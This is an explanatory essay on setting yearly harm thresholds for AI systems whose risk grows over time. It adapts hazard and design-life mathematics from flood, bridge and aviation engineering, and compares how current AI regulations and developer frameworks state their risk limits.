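# Setting yearly harm thresholds for AI systems whose risk grows over their lifetime

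## Lifetime risk, yearly risk and what growth does to them

A lifetime risk target is the highest acceptable probability that a stated harm occurs at least once during a stated period of use. For example, a regulator might require an AI system to have no more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years of service before allowing it on the market, or a developer might set such a target for its own product. Oversight usually works in shorter periods, with regulators renewing permissions and developers publishing reports every year or so. They therefore need a yearly threshold, which is the highest acceptable probability of the same harm in a given year.

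A lifetime risk target is easy to convert into a yearly limit when the risk stays the same from year to year. There is little reason to expect that of an AI system, because more people use it over time, the developer replaces its model with a stronger one, and the computing power available to it grows. A yearly limit that suits the first year can therefore allow a lifetime risk several times the target. Engineers who design dikes and offshore wind farms face the same problem with a changing climate, and most of the mathematics comes from their work.

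The word "risk" has two meanings in this literature. *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013), a paper on floods and other extremes, uses it for the probability of an event with substantial consequences. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), which proposes a system for monitoring deployed AI, uses it for the expected magnitude of harm, which adds up the harm from every possible outcome weighted by its likelihood. A lifetime target needs the first meaning because its purpose is to keep one particular harm from happening even once, and an expected loss can treat a small chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a large number of minor nuisances. Under the first meaning, severity affects the calculation only through the definition of the stated harm.

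### When the risk is the same every year

A process is stationary if it has the same probability distribution every year. For such a process, let p be the yearly probability of the stated harm and N the number of years. The probability of a year without the harm is 1 − p. If the years are independent, meaning that what happens in one year does not affect the probability of harm in another, the probability that the harm does not occur during the whole period is (1 − p)^N. This probability is called the system's reliability. The lifetime probability of the harm is R = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

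R = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (Raillard, Poppeschi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula for wind farms off the French coast. A structure with a 1% chance of failure each year has a chance of 0.99^30, or about 74%, of lasting thirty years, so roughly one such structure in four fails within that time.

A regulator starts from the other end, with R fixed and p unknown:

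p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/N)

In an example from Rootzén and Katz, a 5% chance of a flood over 50 years corresponds to a 1 in 975 chance in any single year, which engineers call a 975-year return period.

A hypothetical AI system might have a lifetime risk target of 1% over five years. These numbers are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted them. The formula gives p = 1 − 0.99^(1/5), or 0.2008%, so a constant yearly risk of about 0.20% just meets the target. Dividing 1% by five gives almost the same answer, but this shortcut works only for small risks. A 20% risk in each of five years adds up to 100%, while the true lifetime probability is 67%.

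### When the risk changes from year to year

A process is non-stationary if its probability distribution changes from year to year. Each year then needs its own probability of harm, and the chance of getting through all N years without harm is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Raillard and colleagues use such a product for waves, and Rootzén and Katz use one for high temperatures.

The product is easier to handle in terms of the hazard, the expected number of events of the stated harm in a year. For small values the hazard nearly equals the yearly probability: a hazard of 0.002 means a yearly probability of 0.1998%. Pandey (2024), in *Reliability Analysis in the Changing Climate*, sets out the standard model, the non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a rate that may rise or fall over time. The probability of exactly k events in a period depends only on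 Λ, the expected total for that period, and equals Λ^k e^(−Λ) / k!. Setting k to zero gives the chance of no event at all, e^(−Λ). The expected total is just the sum of the yearly hazards, so the lifetime probability is:

R = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N))

Read and Vogel (2016), in *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards*, take the same expression from survival analysis, the statistical study of the time until a death or a failure. They warn that an analyst who ignores a rising trend can grossly overestimate a system's reliability.

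Lifetime risk depends only on the sum of the yearly hazards, so two systems with the same hazards in a different order have the same lifetime risk. When hazards change from year to year, the length of the period is not enough to calculate that risk. Rootzén and Katz point out that for structures one must also know which years the period covers, since a dike in service from 2065 faces different floods than one in service from 2015.

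Economists have begun to apply hazard calculations to AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the danger that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. In its simple example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. In its main scenario, the probability is 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Unlike a probability, a cumulative hazard can exceed one because it counts expected events.

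People confuse the expected number of harmful events with the probability of at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and equate the probability of at least one harmful output with 1. The expected number is one a day, but the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−1), about 63%. Rootzén and Katz found the same probability for an older definition of the hundred-year event, the level expected to be exceeded once in the next hundred years. They called such odds completely unacceptable when the event is a catastrophe.

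The formula assumes that the years are independent given the hazards. For AI, the qualifier "given the hazards" matters because nobody knows the hazards. Suppose a developer has overlooked a flaw that makes its system twice as dangerous as the developer believes. The flaw raises the risk in every year, so the years are not independent given the developer's estimate, even if they are independent given the true hazards.

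Dependence between years matters less when the cumulative hazard is small. Take Gan's cumulative hazard of 1.39 and suppose the true value is equally likely to be zero or double that. The average hazard is unchanged, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%, because half the time there is no danger. With a cumulative hazard of 0.06, the probability falls only from 5.8% to 5.7%. For targets of a few percent, getting the average hazard right therefore matters much more than accounting for dependence between years.

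### Five years of doubling

The growth factor is the number by which the hazard is multiplied each year. Suppose the invented system starts at its constant-risk allowance, a hazard of 0.00201, and has a growth factor of two.

| Year | Hazard if constant | Lifetime risk so far | Hazard if doubling | Lifetime risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.20% | 0.0020 | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.40% | 0.0040 | 0.60% |
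| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.60% | 0.0080 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.80% | 0.0161 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 1.0% | 0.0322 | 6.0% |

Over five years, the constant hazards sum to 5 times the first year's. The doubling hazards sum to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 times the first year's, so the five-year risk is 1 − exp(−31 × 0.00201), or about 6.0%, which is six times the target. The system passes its first yearly check but uses up the five-year allowance about halfway through the third year.

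More than half of the total hazard falls in the fifth year. In scenarios for advanced AI, the hazard can be even more concentrated. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying international restraint in AI development, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months of a period of very fast progress. A good record in the early years is poor evidence about such a system's lifetime risk, because most of the hazard comes later.

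### Where the growth comes from

For an AI system the hazard splits naturally into two factors:

hazard = exposure × probability of severe harm per use

Exposure is how much people use the system, counted in users, queries, hours or tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies the product formula to queries instead of years. If each query has its own small probability of producing dangerous output, the chance of at least one such output is one minus the product of each query's chance of not producing one. A test that finds no dangerous output can therefore mislead, because developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries and the public then sends billions a day.

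The first source of growth is adoption. If use doubles and nothing else changes, the hazard doubles. In practice, other things often change too, because new users bring new uses. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk sits in the few queries most likely to draw out the bad behaviour, so the per-use probability is an average over a very uneven mix. Their forecasts assume that the public's queries resemble the test queries, which is a form of stationarity assumption.

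Capability affects the second factor. A stronger model can give more useful help to a person with bad intentions, and as an agent it can do more damage by itself. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits the risk from AI agents into the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and the "blast radius", which is the accounts, records or money the action can reach. Severity and blast radius matter for a yearly threshold only insofar as they increase the number of actions that cause the stated harm. The paper also warns against estimating the probability from past data, because harmful actions are rare and attackers work to make any historical estimate obsolete.

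Compute, the processing power of specialised chips, affects both factors. Developers use it to train models, which raises capability, and to run them for customers, which allows more copies and more use. Multiplying the growth of compute by the growth of adoption and capability would therefore count the same growth twice. Compute can also reduce the hazard when it is used for safety research. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its compute among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety.

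If people use the invented system a billion times a day, keeping the first year's hazard at 0.00201 requires an average probability of severe harm per use of about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one in 180 trillion. The method of Angell and colleagues, which samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and then corrects for the difference, can estimate probabilities around one in ten thousand from 500 samples. That is a real advance in efficiency, but the required probability is still some ten orders of magnitude smaller. The comparison is a little unfair because they measure harmful outputs, very few of which would ever lead to a catastrophe. Even so, the gap rules out testing the per-use probability of catastrophe directly.

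### How fast the sources are growing

*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year (with a 90% interval of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. The computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter grows more slowly, at 2.5 times a year.

Epoch AI measures capability by combining many tests into one index. The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. METR, another research organisation, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Progress on this measure also sped up in October 2024, by 40% according to Epoch AI.

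The best-known measure of adoption is OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users, which Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts at more than 1.2 billion in December 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's earlier figures of 250 million for October 2024 and 800 million for October 2025. Weekly users grew by a factor of 3.2 in the first year and about 1.5 in the next 14 months, so even adoption, the simplest of the three sources of growth, does not have a constant growth factor.

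None of these figures measures risk. The user count is a poor measure even of use, because a person may send one query a week or a thousand, and because OpenAI now also sells agents that run all the time and act without a prompt. Training compute is an input with no fixed relation to harm. The index and METR's task lengths measure what models can do in tests, most of it harmless, and not how often people are harmed. Counts of AI incidents come closer to measuring risk, but they have problems of their own.

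An analyst who borrows one of these growth rates for the hazard because it is convenient largely determines the lifetime risk by that choice. In the running example, a growth factor of 1.5, taken from last year's growth in ChatGPT users, gives a lifetime risk of 2.6%. With the same starting hazard, a factor of five, taken from growth in training compute, gives 79%.

### What safeguards can offset

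Growth in exposure or capability need not raise the hazard. If use grows by half in a year and better safeguards cut the probability of severe harm per use by a third, the hazard stays the same. Angell and colleagues report that work on alignment, which trains models to behave as their developers intend, has significantly reduced the likelihood of harmful outputs, even as models have become more capable.

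The safeguards have to keep improving, though. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical system introduces a safeguard at the start that cuts each year's hazard to half of what it would have been, while the underlying danger still doubles every year. Lifetime risk falls from 6.0% to 3.1%, which is still three times the target. A single halving only delays each level of hazard by one year, so keeping the hazard constant requires a new halving every year.

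The hazard climbs much more steeply in Gan's scenario. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the monthly ceiling he considers, and safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach that ceiling. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. If research achieved that in each year of the running example, the hazard would shrink by 28% a year instead of doubling, and lifetime risk would be about 0.6%.

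That last number deserves little trust, because the 0.36 comes from a scenario about a different harm over a different period and, as Gan says, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. A developer who wants credit for future safeguards in a yearly threshold is asking the regulator to accept a growth factor below one based on research that has not yet been done.

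## What a lifetime risk target must specify: the harm, the period and the system

No regulator could enforce the running example's lifetime risk target of 1% over five years, because it doesn't specify which harm must not happen, how severe that harm has to be, or whether the 1% applies to one model or to everything the developer sells. A complete target has four parts: a severity, a probability, a period, and the system or group of systems whose risk counts. If one part is missing, two developers can both claim to meet the same 1% target while one accepts eighteen times as much risk as the other.

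### The harm and its probability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term risk threshold for a limit on estimated risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. Severity can be expressed as a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage, or an earlier event that makes harm possible, such as terrorists acquiring a biological weapon. The likelihood of the earlier event is usually easier to estimate, but deciding what likelihood to accept is harder because the regulator must also judge how often the event would lead to deaths.

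To choose the probability, regulators can look at the risks people already accept in daily life, copy another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to copy, and many now limit any one person's risk of death to one in a million a year. They agree far less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths. British regulators accepted a yearly probability of one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators accepted one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Because these limits differ by a factor of 100,000, an AI regulator could cite precedents for very different probabilities.

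Maritime regulators weighed risks against benefits by using aviation's revenues and safety record to work out how much benefit should come with the risk of one death, then applying that ratio to ships. This method would be hard to apply to AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

A lifetime risk target must also specify which scenarios count toward it. US launch regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. If an AI regulator instead split a single 1% target for all catastrophes into separate 1% targets for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the permitted risk would triple to about 3%.

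A target also needs rules for which places and causes count. The US nuclear regulator applies its limit for individuals to people within one mile of a plant, and its limit for society to those within fifty miles. An AI target probably has to cover the whole world, because developers sell their services everywhere. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal test of causation, which is whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They suggest that a threshold could then cover only direct effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user but not the harm to a worker who loses a job to AI. For harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, they would usually count only the increase that AI causes.

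### What other industries count

The bridge design specifications of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, AASHTO (2010), give a lifetime target and its yearly equivalent. The lifetime target is a reliability index of 3.5 over a bridge's 75-year design life. The index is the average margin of strength over load, in standard deviations, so a higher number means a safer bridge. An index of 3.5 corresponds to a chance of about 2 in 10,000 that the load exceeds the strength at some point in the 75 years.

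The same bridge has a yearly probability of 2.7 in a million and a yearly index of 4.6. AASHTO therefore warns engineers to be careful when comparing indices. An engineer who mistook 3.5 for a yearly target would allow about 75 times the intended risk.

The target applies to a single girder. A whole bridge is usually safer, because neighbouring girders take up some of the load when one begins to fail.

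AASHTO's yearly figure is the lifetime figure divided by 75. This works because of two assumptions that the engineers who calibrated the code had to make: maintenance would preserve each bridge's original strength, and traffic loads would not grow (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007, *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code*). They had no reliable American truck data, so they took 9,250 trucks from a survey in Ontario, treated them as two weeks of heavy traffic, and extrapolated to the heaviest load in 75 years, a period nearly 2,000 times as long. An AI developer could not extrapolate from two weeks of user data in the same way, because both the model and its users will be different next year.

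Aviation uses a much shorter period, the flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues report that 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. The FAA's 2024 replacement, *System Design and Analysis*, still uses an average probability per flight-hour. The guidance is voluntary, and manufacturers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying regulation.

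The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each kind of failure, and an aircraft has many. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that, or one in a billion hours. European guidance describes the rarest class of failure as one not expected to happen in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

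A limit on accidents per flight hour allows more accidents as people fly more. At a rate of one accident per 10 million hours, 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year have 1.5 accidents a year. If the fleet doubles, it has three, although every aircraft still meets the standard. A limit per query would likewise allow more harm as use of an AI system grows, so it could not replace a yearly threshold unless somebody also capped the number of queries.

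| Field | Harm | Limit | Period | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bridges | Load exceeds strength | 2 in 10,000 | 75 years | One girder |
| US aircraft | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | One flight-hour | One failure condition |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | One year | One plant |
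| US rocket launches | Casualties among the public | 0.0001 expected casualties | One launch | Debris, toxic release and blast together |

The nuclear industry has two limits because many safety regulators distinguish risks they would never allow from risks they would allow under certain conditions. Between the two limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The launch figure limits the expected number of casualties, whereas the others limit the probability of an accident.

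For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of twelve months, which fits the business year. Industrial risk assessment also usually uses a one-year period, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

However, some harms take longer. A group that gets help from a model this year might need several years to build a biological weapon, and a twelve-month limit on harm would miss the attack. A regulator could avoid this by counting each harm against the year in which people used the system to cause it, however late the harm occurs. But then nobody could finalize a year's total for a long time.

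### How present AI rules state their limits

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition makes the severity clear, but it uses the words "foreseeable and material" instead of a probability and sets no time period.

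The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, again without specifying a probability or a period. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes nearer to a numerical limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who follow the code must apply criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. The margin should allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get round. Developers may report their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or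 as a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. The second form gives a severity and a probability but no period, and a 1% chance of a billion euros in damage each year is a greater risk than a 1% chance over a model's life of several years.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the commitments allow a company to define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the system. A company can therefore keep its commitment without stating a probability.

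OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But its thresholds are levels of capability, with no probability or period attached. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten, also tied safety standards to what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues describe both as ladders, on which each level of capability triggers a set of protections. Meta used its thresholds more like tripwires, which lead to outcomes such as not releasing the model.

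An incident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far short of severe harm as OpenAI's framework defines it. A 1% target for SB 53's catastrophic harm is much stricter than a 1% target for OpenAI's severe harm, because smaller disasters are more common than larger ones.

A developer could fill the gap by publishing its own estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. According to the MIRI essay, no major AI laboratory was known to have done so as of December 2025.

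### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safety measures, for example the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Developers prefer these thresholds because they can test what a model does, whereas estimating the probability of a catastrophe means guessing how many people would misuse the model, how competent they would be and how well society would defend itself. A threshold based on training compute is even easier to check, but Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny, because compute is a poor guide to risk.

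A capability threshold does not account for how much people use the system. If a model stays just below the threshold while its number of users grows tenfold, its hazard may also grow tenfold without triggering any response. A capability threshold also does not specify a period. It cannot by itself keep a system within a lifetime target, although it may be part of a policy that does.

Koessler and colleagues also argue that capability thresholds chosen without a risk threshold may allow much more risk from one danger than from another. A developer might be strict about persuasion but lax about autonomy without noticing. With a common unit, such as expected deaths, developers could see where safety work does the most good. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it was acceptable all along. A fixed limit also leaves developers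 free to find cheaper or better safety measures as the technology changes.

However, the estimates are poor. There is little data on past incidents, and companies know about their models and users while governments know about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure, so each lacks information the other holds. Raman and colleagues warn that an estimate for a rare or novel catastrophe may produce a very broad range of plausible values rather than a clear line. Suppose the yearly threshold is 0.20%, as in the running example, and experts put the yearly risk between 0.01% and 1%. The regulator can't tell whether the system meets the threshold without also deciding which end of the range counts. A regulator who insists on a safety margin would require the upper end to be below 0.20%, and this system would fail.

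A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues propose splitting an estimate into steps and giving each step to different assessors. For a biological attack, separate assessors might estimate how much the model helps with the idea, acquiring the material, producing it, preparing it and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one person to steer the overall estimate, but somebody still has to combine the steps, and errors in the steps multiply.

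They recommend choosing a risk threshold first, modeling how a system could cause the harm, and then finding the capability level at which the risk would become too high. Developers would mainly act on the capability threshold. Until estimates improve, the risk threshold would inform decisions but not settle them. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the risk threshold.

That division of work is reasonable, but developers have mostly adopted only half of it. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that frontier developers rely on capability thresholds, often without the safety margins that regulatory documents require. These thresholds show whether a harm is possible but often neglect how likely it is. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that this makes safety measures harder to justify, because nothing ties the measures to a definite harm. The weakness of risk estimates is a good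 reason not to let one number decide every release, but a much weaker reason not to state the number, since without it nobody can tell whether a capability threshold is too loose.

### Whose lifetime counts

The worked example assumed one system in service for five years, but few AI models last that long. OpenAI began offering GPT-4.5 to software developers on 27 February 2025 and stopped 137 days later. A bridge engineer can set the period of the target to the life of the structure, but an AI regulator has to decide whether the target applies to the model, the product, the developer or the whole industry.

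Suppose a 1% lifetime risk target applies to each model separately, and each new release counts as a new model. A developer with four releases a year makes 20 in five years. If each release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With five such developers, there would be 100 releases and the probability would be about 63%, even though every model met its target.

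The 18% is close to the worst case. If all 20 models shared a single flaw, so that either the first one causes the catastrophe or none does, the total would be just 1%. Successive models from one developer probably share some flaws because they come from similar data and methods, so the true figure could be anywhere between 1% and 18%. A regulator who cannot tell how closely the models are related has little reason to count on the lower figure.

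The result changes if the 1% covers five years of service. GPT-4.5's 137 days make up 7.5% of five years, so at a constant hazard the model could use 7.5% of the allowance, or about 0.075%. Its successors would share the rest. If 20 models served in turn for three months each, each could have a risk of about 0.05%, for a total of 1%.

Attaching the target to a product such as ChatGPT, which continues while the models inside it change, would therefore prevent most of the multiplication, but it would create other problems. A developer can rename a product or run several models side by side, so the regulator must add up their hazards. Developers also often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has access, as Ziosi and colleagues note, so the period should start with internal use, not the public launch. Other companies adapt models and build them into their own products,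 and there is no standard way to list who depends on whom.

A target for the developer as a whole is harder to evade, but the public is still exposed to every developer at once. Five developers that each keep within 1% over five years can produce a total risk of 4.9%. To keep the industry within 1%, a regulator would have to give each about 0.2% and reduce the shares whenever a new company entered the market, which existing developers would surely oppose. The alternative is to let the total rise with the number of companies.

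Renewing a target increases the total risk, as new releases do. If a regulator sets a five-year target of 1% and renews it each time it expires, the probability of catastrophe over ten periods, or 50 years, is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Keeping the 50-year probability at 1% would require a target of about 0.1% for each period.

How the target renews also matters. With fixed five-year periods, a developer could put nearly all of the first period's risk into its last year and nearly all of the second's into its first, for a total of about 2% in two years. A rolling target, under which any five consecutive years must stay within 1%, prevents this. It does not lower the 9.6%, because allowance still becomes available as old years drop out of the calculation.

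A regulator could reasonably accept a 9.6% risk over 50 years, because people who live with a technology for that long also get its benefits for that long. But the regulator should make that choice openly, because a person who hears "1%" is unlikely to realize that the risk over 50 years is about one in ten.

Giving each new model its own allowance can also hide growth in risk. When the hazard in the running example doubles every year, the first 1% allowance lasts two and a half years. Suppose the developer replaces the model each time an allowance runs out and claims a new one, while the hazard continues to double. The second allowance lasts about ten and a half months, the third seven and a half months, and each one in the fifth year less than four months. By the end of year five, the developer has used six allowances and reached the same 6.0% lifetime risk as before, though no model has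 exceeded its own 1%. A regulator would miss the increase by looking only at each model's total, but would notice it by tracking how quickly developers asked for new allowances.

### Risk that builds up and risk taken in one decision

A hazard per year suits harm that can happen at any time while people use the system, but some risk arises in a single step. Koessler and colleagues think the risks from frontier AI could largely come from a small number of "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

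If a company switches off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, no new misuse of that chatbot can occur. But if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, others can copy them and keep using them for as long as they like. The resulting risk may have no end date, so a five-year target would count only part of it. For such a model, the regulator would need either a much longer period or a separate limit on the decision to publish.

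NASA sets its risk limit per mission, accepting a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, according to the MIRI essay. Converting that into a yearly or lifetime risk requires knowing the number of missions. With two missions a year for 30 years, the probability of losing at least one crew would be about 20%.

The essay also describes a decision that the physicist Arthur Compton expected to face only once. During the Manhattan Project, he resolved to leave if the probability that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. The essay compares this with a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% to 10%, more than 10,000 times higher. It acknowledges that the survey concerns the total risk from a whole field, not the yearly risk from one project. Because the two figures differ in both period and system, their exact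 ratio is meaningless, though a gap that wide would remain even after a large correction.

A system may carry both kinds of risk. Let q₁, q₂, …, q_M be the probabilities that each of M decisions brings about the harm. If these risks are independent of each other and of the yearly hazards, the lifetime risk is:

R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_M) × exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N))

Each risk must appear only once in this calculation. If a release makes misuse possible and the misuse then happens gradually, that risk belongs in the yearly hazards. Counting it again as a risk of the release would overstate the system's risk.

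Suppose the developer in the running example plans two major releases a year for five years, each with a one-off risk of 0.05% that nobody can undo. The ten releases use up half of the 1% target and leave half for ordinary use, so the constant yearly threshold falls from 0.20% to 0.10%. If the developer planned four such releases a year, the twenty releases would use up the whole target, and the yearly threshold would have to be zero.

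## Matching the lifetime reliability of a constant-risk system

Many safety standards assume constant risk. For example, a rule that a dike must hold back the "100-year flood" has a clear meaning only if the chance of such a flood is the same every year. When hydrologists found that the chance was changing, they had to decide what the rule should mean, and they have proposed at least six answers. A regulator would face the same question if it applied a yearly limit designed for constant risk, such as the 0.20% in the running example, to an AI system whose risk grows.

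Of the six answers, equivalent reliability carries over best to AI. It requires a system with changing risk to be as likely to get through its lifetime without the harm as a constant-risk system that meets the standard. Some of the other five sound just as sensible but give absurd results when risk grows quickly.

### Why the "100-year flood" loses its meaning

A 100-year flood is a water level that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. If that chance never changes, the average wait for such a flood is 100 years, and a century has, on average, one year with one. Engineers could use any of these descriptions and design the same dike.

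Emil Gumbel, a pioneer in the statistics of extremes, warned in 1941 that the theory requires the climate and river basin to stay the same, both while people collect the data and during the years they want to predict, according to Chance's *Quantifying the Risk of Extreme Events Under Climate Change*.

In a hypothetical example from Rootzén and Katz, the level of a 100-year flood in the 2015 climate becomes that of a 90-year flood in the 2065 climate and a 70-year flood in the 2100 climate. An engineer told to build a dike for the 100-year flood therefore can't tell how high to build it without knowing which year's climate to use. Recalculating the level every year would give a clear answer each time, but nobody can rebuild a dike every year.

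When floods become more frequent over time, even the average gap between them is no longer a single number. Pandey shows that the average wait for the first flood is longer than the average gap between the first and the second, which is longer than the next gap, and so on.

### Expected waiting time

Olsen, Lambert and Haimes (1998), in *Risk of Extreme Events Under Nonstationary Conditions*, kept the idea of an average wait and adapted it to changing odds. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities that the water rises above the dike in each year. The expected waiting time until the first flood is:

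T = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + …

Each term is the chance that the wait for a flood reaches a given year. The first term is 1 because the wait always includes the first year, and the second is the chance that the first year passes without a flood. With a constant probability p, the sum is 1/p, the ordinary return period. To meet a 100-year standard, an engineer raises the dike until T reaches 100.

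The sum has no last term, so it includes years after the dike has gone out of service. In the running example, the expected waiting time would be 8.6 years if the hazard kept doubling after the fifth year, and 35 years if it stayed at its fifth-year level. A developer who plans to switch the system off after five years has no use for either waiting time, and the lifetime risk is 6.0% in both cases.

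When the yearly risk changes over time, we also can't infer much about the danger in any particular year from the average wait. For example, a dike might have a 50% chance of flooding in its first year, no chance for the next 197 years, and a certain flood in year 199. Its average wait is 100 years, the same as for a dike with a constant 1% yearly risk.

The endless sum is also awkward to calculate. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, report that an acceptable approximation can take from tens to thousands of terms. As a shortcut, they propose calculating the return period as if the current year's probability would stay constant. The error was about 5% for the best parameters they tested. However, the shortcut works only if the return period changes slowly, and in the running example the return period falls from 498 years to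 249 between the first year and the second.

### Expected number of exceedances

The French electricity company EDF needed to know how hot future summers might get, both to check the installations it was already running and to design new ones that would last until the end of the century, as Parey, Hoang and Dacunha-Castelle (2010), in *How to estimate future high temperature return levels?*, explain. Parey and her colleagues defined the 100-year temperature by counting. It is the level that temperatures should exceed once, on average, in the next 100 years. For a general return period of T years the condition is:

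p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T = 1

This sum has a finite number of terms, so it is easier to calculate than the waiting time. However, as with the million queries a day, one expected event still means about a 63% chance of at least one. A trend in the yearly risk cannot bring that chance below 63%, because for a given sum, the chance of getting through every year without an event is highest when the risk is the same each year.

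An engineer who wants a much lower probability therefore has to choose a much longer period. For a dike with a 5% flood risk over 50 years, that means forecasting floods for the next 975 years, even though the dike will last only 50.

### Design life level and its worst-year variant

Rootzén and Katz dropped the return period. An engineer first states the years of service and the acceptable probability R of at least one flood during those years, then finds the level x that satisfies:

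(1 − p₁(x))(1 − p₂(x)) … (1 − p_N(x)) = 1 − R

Here p₁(x) is the probability that the water rises above x in the first year, and N is the number of years in service. Rootzén and Katz call x the design life level. The calculation includes only the years in service.

They illustrate it with an imaginary dike in service from 2015 to 2064. The highest water level in each year follows a generalized extreme value distribution, a standard choice for yearly maxima, and both its typical level and its spread grow by 0.2% a year. For a 5% chance of flooding over the 50 years, the dike would have to be 10.9 m high if the climate stayed as it was in 2015, but 11.5 m high with the trend. If the builders ignored the trend and built it 10.9 m high, the flood risk over the same period would be about 6.5% under the same model.

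For the same dike with the same 5% risk, the expected waiting time for a flood above 11.5 m is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if the trend stops when the dike retires.

Rootzén and Katz also propose a variant, the minimax design life level, which limits the probability in the worst single year:

the largest of p₁(x), p₂(x), …, p_N(x) must be no more than p

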